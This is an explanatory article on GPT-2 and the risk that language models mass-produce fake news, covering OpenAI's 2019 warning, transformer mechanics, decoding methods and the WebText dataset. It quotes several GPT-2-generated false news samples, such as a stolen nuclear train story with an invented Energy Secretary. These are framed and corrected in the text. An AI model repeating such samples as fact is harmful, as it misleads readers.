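# GPT-2 and the risk that large language models write convincing fake news

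## GPT-2 and the warning OpenAI gave with it

GPT-2 is a computer program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, then a non-profit research group in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. Given one or two sentences in the style of a news report, GPT-2 could make up the rest, including named officials and quotations. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles first among the malicious uses OpenAI could imagine. Partly for that reason, OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first.

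False news was already a political issue. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, recalled the FBI's conclusion that Russia had used false news reports, spread through social media, to try to sway voters in the 2016 US presidential election. Such an organised, covert effort to shape opinion, often by a state or a hired firm, is called an influence operation. Kahn pointed out that in 2016 people still had to write the stories themselves.

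Kahn printed a sample that OpenAI had supplied. A person wrote the first two sentences, about a train carriage of nuclear material that had been stolen in Cincinnati and not found. GPT-2 continued the story with an email from the Department of Energy to Ohio news outlets and a statement from "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary", and added that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not yet released any information. The agencies are real, but the Energy Secretary at the time was Rick Perry, and the "Research Triangle Park" that the story assigns to the University of Cincinnati is in North Carolina. A reader who knows neither fact will find little to object to.

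### How such a program works, in outline

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word, given the text so far. The text the user supplies is called the prompt.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opens with a sample that GPT-2 wrote from the prompt "Russia has declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally". To continue a prompt, the model gives each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Here, a verb such as "fired" would probably get a high probability and "purple" almost none. The program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, often after dropping the unlikely ones, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. In this sample,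 GPT-2 wrote that Trump had "fired a missile in the air", then added a Russian statement, a worried White House, and a paragraph of background on Moscow's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which did happen.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. OpenAI warned in its documentation, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face quotes on its GPT-2 page, that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". This is a defect for most uses, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a false story.

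The model calculates these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To set them, the training software takes a stretch of existing text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this across millions of documents. Anyone with a copy of the finished parameters can run the model, so the later argument over whether to release GPT-2 was essentially about whether to release the file containing them.

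Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. GPT-2's predecessor, the 2018 GPT model, depended on it. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained GPT on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as answering school exam questions. Fine-tuning can also shape the style and subject of a model's writing. As an example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews in 2019 so that users could specify the star rating and product category of the review it wrote. Someone with a stock of propaganda could fine-tune the model on that instead.

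Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, distinguished misinformation, which is false information shared without intent to harm, from disinformation, which is shared in order to cause harm. Other writers emphasize intent to deceive. Under either definition, the same false text can be misinformation or disinformation, depending on the intent of the person sharing it. The Cincinnati story was a demonstration when OpenAI gave it to a journalist. It would have been disinformation if someone had posted it to frighten people in Ohio, and misinformation if a frightened resident had then passed it on in good faith. Wardle and Derakhshan considered "fake news" an inadequate term for all of this, but it remains a convenient name for the narrower category that worried OpenAI, fabricated or misleading text presented as a news report.

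### One design in four sizes

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model trained on enough varied web text would learn tasks such as translation and summarising without being trained specifically for them. It did, to a limited extent. The largest model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, when systems that looked up documents managed 30 to 50%, and its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues called this performance far from usable in practice, and did not discuss how the model might be misused.

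The GPT-2 paper mentions news writing only once, and the example is almost a joke. The researchers gave the model two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and printed the best of ten continuations. It has a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, several quotations and a measured tone, but it also gives the unicorns four horns. Together with the 4.1%, the sample shows that the model was a poor source of facts but rather good at imitating the way journalists present them.

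Radford and colleagues trained four models of the same design. OpenAI later explained in the notes to its code that the parameter counts it first published were wrong "due to an error". The smallest model therefore appears as 117M (117 million parameters) in texts from early 2019, while the same model appears as 124M in later ones.

| Parameters as given in the February 2019 paper | Parameters as given later | Layers (successive rounds of calculation) | Numbers used to represent each token |
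|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542M | 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 |

OpenAI gave the exact figure for the largest model, 1,558M parameters, in a follow-up in August 2019. The corrections to the parameter counts are small, about 6% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest, and no finding depends on them. The name also causes confusion. Radford and colleagues used "GPT-2" only for the largest model, but later writers use it for all four, so a claim about what "GPT-2" can do may be based on a model with a twelfth of the parameters.

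The smallest of the four is equivalent to the original GPT of a year earlier. The largest has more than ten times GPT's parameters, and OpenAI trained it on more than ten times as much data, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Otherwise the two designs differ only in details. GPT-2 is tiny compared with the largest models of late 2026, which have a trillion parameters or more. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of its class from scratch at around $20 in June 2024.

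### The warning

OpenAI's list of malicious uses had four entries:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating the production of spam and phishing messages (phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money)

OpenAI listed ways that models like GPT-2 might be misused and noted that there might be others nobody could yet foresee. It also listed uses it hoped for, including writing assistants and better translation.

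OpenAI's argument behind the four entries was that its results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that technology was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". OpenAI gave no figures for this claim, which covered a whole family of techniques, of which GPT-2 was the newest. It concluded that the public would need to become more sceptical of text found online, much as deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video or images of people) already called for scepticism about pictures.

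OpenAI based its warning mostly on its own trials of GPT-2. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that soon after the tests began, the staff found they could produce "malicious-esque content quite easily". This was the staff's own impression, and OpenAI was fairly open about its limits. The samples in the announcement were hand-picked. GPT-2 gave a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or described fires burning under water. The journalists at MIT Technology Review who tried the model found that much of its output was gibberish that seemed coherent on the surface, or looked copied from online news.

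OpenAI's wording was also tentative. It called its decision to hold the model back "an experiment" and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Clark spoke of what the technology could do if it matured, which he estimated would take "one or two years". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own review nine months later, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) conceded that the organisation had been unsure how best to characterise the disinformation risk when it raised it. The press reported very little of this hesitation. The Independent's headline, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), was much firmer than OpenAI's announcement, which does not contain the phrase "too dangerous".

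The date was the least reliable part of the forecast, and Clark came to think this is usually true of forecasts. In a 2024 essay that Willison quoted, Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, borrowed a lesson from financial trading that a person may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when.

### What has to be true for the harm to follow

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, admired the research and shrugged at the warning. "You don't need AI to create fake news," Socher wrote to MIT Technology Review. "People can easily do it." The reply is short but it finds a real gap. A program that writes a plausible false story has not yet harmed anybody, and the world was hardly short of false stories before. For GPT-2, or any model like it, to make matters worse in the way OpenAI feared, six conditions have to hold together:

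1. The text is coherent enough to pass for a news report.
2. The person running the model can steer it to a chosen falsehood. A campaign against a particular candidate has no use for unicorns.
3. Enough readers believe the result.
4. The text costs less than human writing of similar quality, counting the time that people spend on checking samples and throwing out the bad ones.
5. It escapes detection, whether by software, by the staff of a social media platform or by an alert reader.
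6. It reaches people.

The announcement gave direct evidence that GPT-2 could write coherent text, and the samples and the Amazon reviews gave some evidence that a user could steer what it wrote. It included no measurements of whether readers would believe the text, whether it could be detected or how far it would spread, and its claim about cost was an inference. Most of the case was therefore still conjecture in February 2019, which is understandable for a warning issued on the day the model appeared.

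The conditions also affect one another. Coherence affects cost: if half the samples on a subject are usable, an editor reads two on average to get one story, but if one in ten is usable, the editor reads ten, and a competent writer might have written the story in that time. Cost in turn affects how many readers need to believe a story. Spammers make money from messages that nearly everyone ignores because each message costs them almost nothing, and a producer of false news with a cheap enough supply could likewise tolerate a low rate of success. The conditions are therefore matters of degree, and a model that does poorly on one may make up for it on another.

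Better prose does little to extend a false report's reach. The report still needs a website, accounts with followers, or people willing to pass it on, and a language model supplies none of these. Better prose also does little to defeat some methods of detection. Solaiman and colleagues noted that platforms look beyond the words of a post at metadata such as how quickly someone wrote it, how many accounts share one internet address, and who is connected to whom. Those signals can expose a network of fake accounts whether a person or a program wrote its posts. They took some reassurance from this, and judged that a change in how people produce content would not be enough on its own to bring about major misuse. Socher's point holds here in a more careful form. If writing was never the main obstacle for propagandists, automating it helps them less than the samples suggest.

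When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it could not be aware of every threat. This finding is hard to interpret because propagandists may have tried GPT-2 and found it inadequate, or may never have tried it. OpenAI would also have reported much the same thing if an operation had met all six conditions, including the fifth.

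## How predicting the next word produces a coherent page

GPT-2 adds one token at a time and has no separate stage for outlining an article. If a page of its output hangs together, that is because each new token depends on the ones before it. Radford and colleagues express this dependence as a product of probabilities:

p(x) = ∏ p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is a whole text, sₙ is its nth token, the bar means "given", and ∏ means multiplying the terms for every position. The probability of "the Andes Mountains" is therefore the probability of "the", times the probability of "Andes" after "the", times the probability of "Mountains" after "the Andes".

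The formula holds exactly for any text, but the later terms are hard to estimate because the 400th token of an article may depend on any of the 399 before it. N-gram models, an older kind of language model, avoided this problem by ignoring all but the last few words. Those words are enough to predict "Mountains" after "Andes", but they don't show who the article is about.

### From text to tokens

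Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values. GPT-2's vocabulary starts with those 256 and grows through byte pair encoding, a procedure that finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new unit, and repeats. For example, it soon joins "t" and "h" into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". The 256 bytes, 50,000 joined units and one token that marks the end of a document make a vocabulary of 50,257 entries.

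Common words become single tokens, while a rare word or an unusual surname takes several. This is useful for imitating news, which is full of names. A model with a fixed list of whole words has to replace any name outside the list with a marker for "unknown", but GPT-2 can spell out any name, including one it has made up. Because the procedure created separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", Radford and colleagues stopped it from joining letters to punctuation.

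### From tokens to probabilities

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that GPT-2 uses, as a system for machine translation. GPT-2 first looks up a list of numbers for each token, 1,600 of them in the largest version, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The resulting lists then pass through a series of layers, 48 in the largest version. Each layer updates every token's list in two steps.

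The first step, self-attention, brings in information from other tokens. For every token the layer calculates three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The layer multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and takes the average of the values using those weights. In symbols:

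Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token. The small T swaps the rows and columns of K, so that QKᵀ contains the score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns scores into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

The remaining symbol, dₖ, is the number of entries in a key. Sums of many products tend to be large, and large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, which slows training badly. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries. If the entries are independent with a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 64, so a typical score is around 8 above or below zero. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces that distance to around 1.

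Suppose GPT-2 has just written "said" in a story about a scientist called Pérez, and the scaled scores (invented here) are 4 for "Pérez", 2 for "scientists" and 0 for "valley". Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The new list for "said" contains mostly information from "Pérez", so the model can give that name a high probability of coming next. Alec Radford, who led the work, gave VentureBeat a similar example in 2019. He said that after "mister" or "missus", a model can learn to look back through all the previous words for names that are likely to follow.

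Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Without this mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. Each layer also runs several attention calculations in parallel, because a single average would blur different kinds of information, such as who is speaking and whether the sentence is in the past tense.

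In the second step, the layer passes each token's list separately through a small network. The model adds each step's result to the existing list instead of replacing the list. After the last layer, it uses the final token's list to calculate a score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, and another softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The recurrent networks that came before the transformer read text one word at a time, and many of them stored everything they had read in a single fixed-length list of numbers. To use a name from 500 words back, such a network had to preserve it through 500 updates to that list. Attention connects the name to the current word in a single step. However, the model has to score every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs. This is one reason the models of 2019 could handle only a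 page or so.

### What GPT-2 changed from GPT

The 2018 GPT already worked this way. It had 12 layers, and OpenAI trained it on sequences of up to 512 tokens. GPT-2 doubled that limit to 1,024. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the usable context grew from under 400 words to nearly 800, enough for a short news report.

If a news report names a town's mayor in its first sentence and quotes the mayor again 600 tokens later, a model with a limit of 512 tokens can no longer use that first sentence. Unless the name has come up again in between, the model has to make one up. The text can also drift from its topic, because the headline and first paragraph, which usually state it most plainly, can no longer be used either. GPT-2's limit is 1,024 tokens, so it has this problem only in longer texts.

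OpenAI's other changes made it practical to train a model with more layers. Layer normalisation rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard average and spread, which keeps the values manageable from one layer to the next. GPT normalised the list after each step, whereas GPT-2 does so before each step and once more at the end. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) later offered an explanation for why this helps. In the older arrangement, the gradients (the quantities that determine how far training adjusts each parameter) are large near the output when training begins, so engineers have to start with very small adjustments. In the newer arrangement, the gradients are moderate from the start. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes the large gradients only as a possible cause of unstable training.

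Radford and colleagues also scaled down some of GPT-2's starting parameters. The largest model has 48 layers with two steps each, so it adds 96 results to every token's list. If those results were independent and equally variable, the variance of their total would be 96 times that of a single result. Radford and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of these steps by 1/√N, where N is the number of additions, which keeps the variance of the total roughly the same however deep the model is. For N = 96, the factor is about a tenth.

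This let OpenAI go from 12 layers to 48. Extra layers let the model build on its own intermediate results. For instance, one layer might link "he" to "Pérez", and a later one might use that link to predict what "he" does. Radford and colleagues did not measure what each change contributed, so it is unclear from their paper how much of GPT-2's coherence comes from the longer context and how much from the added size and data.

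### Measuring the use of context

One test used to measure the effect of model size was LAMBADA, in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word after reading all of it and none of ten people could guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met both conditions. In one of them, musicians strike up a jig, a courtyard fills with people, and the narrator's feet start tapping. The last sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved", and the missing word is "dancing".

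This is fairly close to what a news story requires. Nearly half of the missing words (48%) are proper nouns, and in more than 80% of the passages the missing word has already appeared. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tried in 2016 scored above 1%, while picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older models, because the researchers had first removed every passage that was easy for a few simple language models.

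GPT-2 did far better, and the larger versions did best.

| Parameters | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Gain for each doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 45.99% | – |
| 355M | 55.48% | 6.3 points |
| 774M | 60.12% | 4.1 points |
| 1.5B | 63.24% | 3.1 points |

Each doubling raised the score by less than the one before, and people score above 95% by OpenAI's figures. The largest model reached 63.24% with the help of a filter against stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". Radford and colleagues added the filter because most of the model's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Without it, the model scored 52.66%. The filter therefore added 10.6 points, more than the 9.5 points between the two smallest models, and it would not help someone generating an article. Even so, 52.66% was a big advance on the 19% that an earlier language model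 had achieved. Copying from the training data explains little of the result. Leaving out every passage that shared a run of eight tokens with GPT-2's training text lowered the score only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

LAMBADA's passages average only 75 tokens, although it is usually described as a test of long-range prediction. Its scores show that a larger model makes better use of the previous few sentences, but not whether GPT-2 made good use of a name that appeared 900 tokens earlier.

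### Choosing a token

Generating text requires a rule for picking each token from a list of probabilities, and the choice of rule affects the result more than one might expect. The obvious rule, called greedy decoding, is to take the most probable token every time. Beam search is a more thorough version that keeps several candidate continuations and ends with the most probable of them. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned beam search as a more advanced method it had yet to explore.

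Looking for the most probable continuation turned out to work very badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the 774M model OpenAI's prompt about English-speaking unicorns. With beam search, the continuation opened with a plausible reference to a scientific journal, then kept repeating the name of Mexico's national university. The researchers found that each time a phrase is repeated, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again. Human writing is much less predictable than this kind of output, and they suggest this is because people try not to state the obvious.

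Sampling from the full list of probabilities fails in the opposite way. From the same prompt, it produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of tokens at the bottom of the list, which are each very improbable but together come up often.

Suppose that at each step four tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the other 50,253 share the remaining 0.10. The model then has a 10% chance of picking one of these unlikely tokens at each step. The chance of avoiding them for 20 tokens, or about one sentence, is 0.9 to the power of 20, which is about 12%. Many unlikely tokens are harmless, and good writing needs some. But one that makes no sense becomes part of the text from which the model calculates everything that follows, and *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) points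 out that training does not expose the model to mistakes of this kind.

There are three common remedies, and the table below applies each of them to this example.

| | Full sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.40 | 0.627 | 0.615 | 0.444 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.385 | 0.278 |
| Third token | 0.15 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Fourth token | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.111 |
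| All others together | 0.10 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the scores before softmax converts them into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i and t is the temperature, the token's new probability is exp(uᵢ/t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where exp(a) means e to the power of a. A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already more likely. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling them to sum to 1. In this example, that nearly eliminates the unlikely tokens because their combined probability of 0.10 is spread evenly among them. A real model's probabilities decline more gradually, so more of the unlikely tokens keep a meaningful chance of being chosen.

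Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the probabilities of the first two tokens become 0.40/0.65 = 0.615 and 0.25/0.65 = 0.385. But k stays fixed while the number of sensible next tokens varies. There may be only two or three after "the Andes", so k = 40 lets in dozens of bad ones, while there may be hundreds after "The scientist named", most of which k = 40 would exclude.

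Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, instead of a fixed number of tokens. In the example, p = 0.9 keeps four tokens, but the number shrinks when one token has nearly all the probability and grows when many tokens are about equally likely.

To compare the methods, Holtzman and colleagues had the 774M model continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted how many passages ended in a loop and calculated the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a low figure means the text is very predictable.

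| Method | Passages that ended in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Full sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Top-k, k = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Nucleus sampling comes closest to human writing on the two measures together. It also came first on a score that combined human ratings with statistics, scoring 0.97 against 0.19 for top-k with k = 40. That score penalises a lack of variety, but variety matters mainly to someone who needs thousands of dissimilar articles rather than one convincing one. The choice of method also affects how easily software can recognise the text as machine-made.

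Other comparisons mostly agree. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* had already found that sampling from the top ten tokens worked much better than beam search. *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) describes stories from nucleus sampling as vivid but prone to sudden shifts of topic. In the same comparison, top-k sampling with k = 40 produced stories ranging from dull ones that stayed on topic for several paragraphs to unintelligible ones.

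For some years it was unclear why dropping unlikely tokens works so well. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that dropping every token below a suitable probability can guarantee that all the remaining tokens are possible in real text. They trace some of the model's errors to its last step, which in the largest GPT-2 derives 50,257 probabilities from only 1,600 numbers. The model therefore cannot set each probability independently, and it gives some impossible tokens a little probability.

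### The unicorn story and its faults

OpenAI generated its own unicorn story using top-k sampling with k = 40. The story, about a page long, shows both what attention does well and what it doesn't do. Dr. Jorge Pérez first appears in the third paragraph, and his name appears eight more times, always spelled correctly and always referring to the same scientist. The setting stays in the Andes, the quotations are sensibly spaced, and the story ends with a cautious remark about DNA testing, as a science report might.

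The facts of the story are much less consistent. The unicorns are described as four-horned one sentence after the scientists name them for "their distinctive horn". They were previously unknown to science, yet the mystery of their origin is almost two centuries old. Their supposed ancestors are first "a lost race of people" and, two paragraphs later, "a lost alien race". In each case the later phrase could easily occur in an article of this type. The earlier phrase was well within the text the model could attend to, but the procedure only requires each token to be reasonably probable and doesn't require the two phrases to be compatible.

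Next-word prediction also explains the failures that OpenAI admitted. The model repeats itself because of the feedback loop that Holtzman and colleagues measured, which top-k sampling at k = 40 reduces but does not eliminate. It describes fires under water because nothing checks whether an event is possible. "Fire", "spread" and "beneath the surface" are all common in reports, and the model avoids combining them only to the extent that its training text did.

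Abrupt changes of topic can begin with one unlucky token. Radford and colleagues printed an unselected sample in which the smallest model was continuing the biography of an American Civil War soldier. Partway through, it produced the token that marks the end of a document, then generated a Reuters report from Moscow about the Syrian opposition and Donald Trump's border wall. The switch was a reasonable continuation after that token, because unrelated pages follow one another in the training text.

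OpenAI's estimate that GPT-2 produces a reasonable sample half the time on familiar subjects is rough. OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or say how many samples its staff had looked at, and the rate would presumably change with the sampling method and the length of the text. VentureBeat left out the condition about familiar subjects and reported the figure as the share of first attempts that were coherent. Radford and colleagues noted that quality was generally lower for prompts as far from ordinary web text as the one about unicorns. A prompt for a false story about a well-known politician is more familiar, so it is probably easier for the model.

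### Why fluency does not require truth

Training rewards GPT-2 for predicting the text of real documents, which favors true statements to some extent. Most web pages that say who proposed the theory of evolution give the correct answer, so that answer is also the most probable. But if a document begins with scientists finding unicorns that speak English, the next sentence is more likely to continue the story than to correct it. A model that predicts text well will therefore continue a false opening as readily as a true one.

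GPT-2 also makes factual errors that the prompt didn't ask for. One of the paper's unselected samples continues a text on Muslim Spain from the heading "Reconquista and Imperial era". The largest model attributes the Christian victory to "Ferdinand IX" at a Battle of Poitiers in March 1189. Spain never had a Ferdinand IX, and Poitiers is in France, where the best-known battles of that name took place in 732 and 1356. The smallest model's version has a "King Alfred II of Sweden" and a Danube that flows from Gibraltar. This is only one pair of samples, but it is relevant to concerns about false news because the larger model is just as wrong about the battle and a casual reader is less likely to notice.

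Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that errors of this kind would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument relates writing statements to judging whether statements are valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, provided that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate overall.

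Birthdays are the simplest case. A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth from a pattern, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a newly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. News contains many similar details, such as ages, vote counts and the names of minor officials. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents word for word, but then it would no longer be a good model of language in general.

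GPT-2 was not trained further to discourage guessing. Later models are, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than GPT-2, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this explanation alongside two others. One is a proof that no language model can avoid such errors on all inputs, and the other partly blames the later training itself.

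A model's probabilities give some indication of how reliable its answers are. When Radford and colleagues asked GPT-2 factual questions, the 1% of answers to which it gave the highest probabilities were correct 63.1% of the time, compared with 4.1% for all its answers. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the writer of *On the Origin of Species*, with a probability of 83.4%. But it also gave "California" 59.2% as the largest US state by land area and "Janet Yellen" 51.5% as the person who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve. The largest state is Alaska, and the president appoints the chair, a post Yellen had held. Someone running the model can look up these percentages, but they don't appear in the text, so readers can't use them to tell the wrong answers from the right one.

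## Training on web pages that Reddit users had shared

GPT-2 imitates the documents OpenAI trained it on, so its skill at writing news reports depends on what those documents were. Researchers had trained most earlier language models on a single kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted one model that would learn many tasks, so they needed text on as many subjects and in as many styles as possible.

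OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 on Common Crawl, a free archive of automatically collected web pages. The archive was many orders of magnitude larger than the datasets then in use, but much of it was junk. Trinh and Le, who used it in 2018, described the content of many documents as "mostly unintelligible", and Radford and colleagues found the same problem in their first experiments. Trinh and Le got their best results by keeping only the documents most similar to their target test, a set of common-sense puzzles. OpenAI did not want to filter the documents this way because that would mean deciding in advance what the model was for.

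Sorting a crawl of the whole web by hand would have been far too expensive, so OpenAI used links that Reddit users had already selected for their own reasons. Users of the social media site post links and vote on each other's posts. A post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and OpenAI kept links with at least 3 karma. Each post starts with one point from its submitter, so two upvotes from other people were enough.

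OpenAI built the dataset, which it named WebText, in four steps:

1. It collected 45 million links from Reddit to other sites, none of them created after December 2017.
2. It ran two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the text of each page from the surrounding code.
3. It removed duplicates and pages in other languages, and cleaned up the rest with rules of thumb that it did not publish.
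4. It removed every Wikipedia page, because many standard tests use text from Wikipedia and a model that had already trained on that text would have an unfair advantage.

Slightly over 8 million documents remained, containing 40 gigabytes of text. Fewer than one in five links had produced a document. The average document has about 5,000 characters, or some 800 words, which is close to the most that GPT-2 can process at once.

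When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the newest links in its training data were more than a year old. Anyone who wanted a false news story about that week had to put the names and events into the prompt.

### News reports as a style

Solaiman and colleagues ranked the most frequent sources in WebText. The New York Times is fifth, the Washington Post seventh, the BBC ninth, the Guardian tenth, CNN thirteenth and Reuters seventeenth. The top sources also include Google, the blog hosts Blogspot and Wordpress, the code-sharing site GitHub, and eBay. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held explained that news is so prominent because OpenAI sampled evenly from the pages that passed the karma test, so whatever is popular on Reddit takes up more of the dataset.

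News reports follow strict conventions. Many open with a dateline, which gives the place and often the date. Reporters usually give the name and position of anyone they quote and a source for each claim. When facts are missing, they note which agency has yet to comment. GPT-2 learned these conventions because each one makes the next token easier to predict. Its story about the stolen train in Cincinnati uses many of them. It even includes a remark about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's silence, because reports of accidents often contain a similar one.

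The training data also included auction listings, computer code and fan sites. OpenAI called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the prompt, and it is more likely to use the wording of news reports when the prompt opens like one. GPT-2 does this far better in English than in any other language because OpenAI removed pages in other languages from the training data. Any danger it posed in 2019 was therefore mainly to English-speaking readers.

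### Tasks that ordinary pages demonstrate

OpenAI wanted variety because ordinary web pages contain what it called "naturally occurring demonstrations" of many tasks, meaning passages in which somebody happens to perform a task in writing. Radford and colleagues printed several for translation. In one, a reporter quotes a Canadian politician's French post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", which the reporter says "translates as" "Lie lie and something will always remain". Another gives the French patent notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its English equivalent. Although nobody wrote these pages to teach translation, a model can predict the English words much better if it relates them to the French words before them.

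In theory, a language model should be able to learn tasks such as translation just by learning to predict text. Developers usually train a translation program on pairs of sentences and reward it for producing the right French words after the English ones. They reward a language model in the same way for predicting every token in a document, including the French words if the document contains a translation. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, though real training may not get anywhere near that point. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training.

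OpenAI tested GPT-2 on translation by giving it a few example pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in WebText, about 500 times less than researchers normally used to train translation programs without paired sentences. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French. The best program trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2 translated poorly, but it had learned something about translation from very little French text.

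To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article. People on the internet write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short summary. The researchers let GPT-2 produce 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. On an average of ROUGE scores, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human one, GPT-2 got 21.4 with the prompt and 15.0 without it. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0. The prompt clearly switched the model to a different kind of writing, though the summaries sometimes confused details such as how many cars were in a crash.

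GPT-2 needed no special training to write a false news story. A headline and a first sentence were enough to prompt one, because the rest of a news story usually follows them in WebText, just as a summary usually follows "TL;DR:".

### What a vote selects

OpenAI took 3 karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link interesting, educational or just funny. Karma doesn't show that a page is accurate, because people vote for satire, hoaxes they find funny, and false reports they believe. They also vote for headlines without opening the page.

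The false pages that passed the filter carried no label, so during training a made-up report of a minister's resignation changed GPT-2's parameters by the same rule as a true one. Votes beyond the threshold made no difference either, and a page with 3 karma counted as much as one with 30,000. GPT-2 therefore learned to continue pages that at least a few people had liked, but not what makes people share a story.

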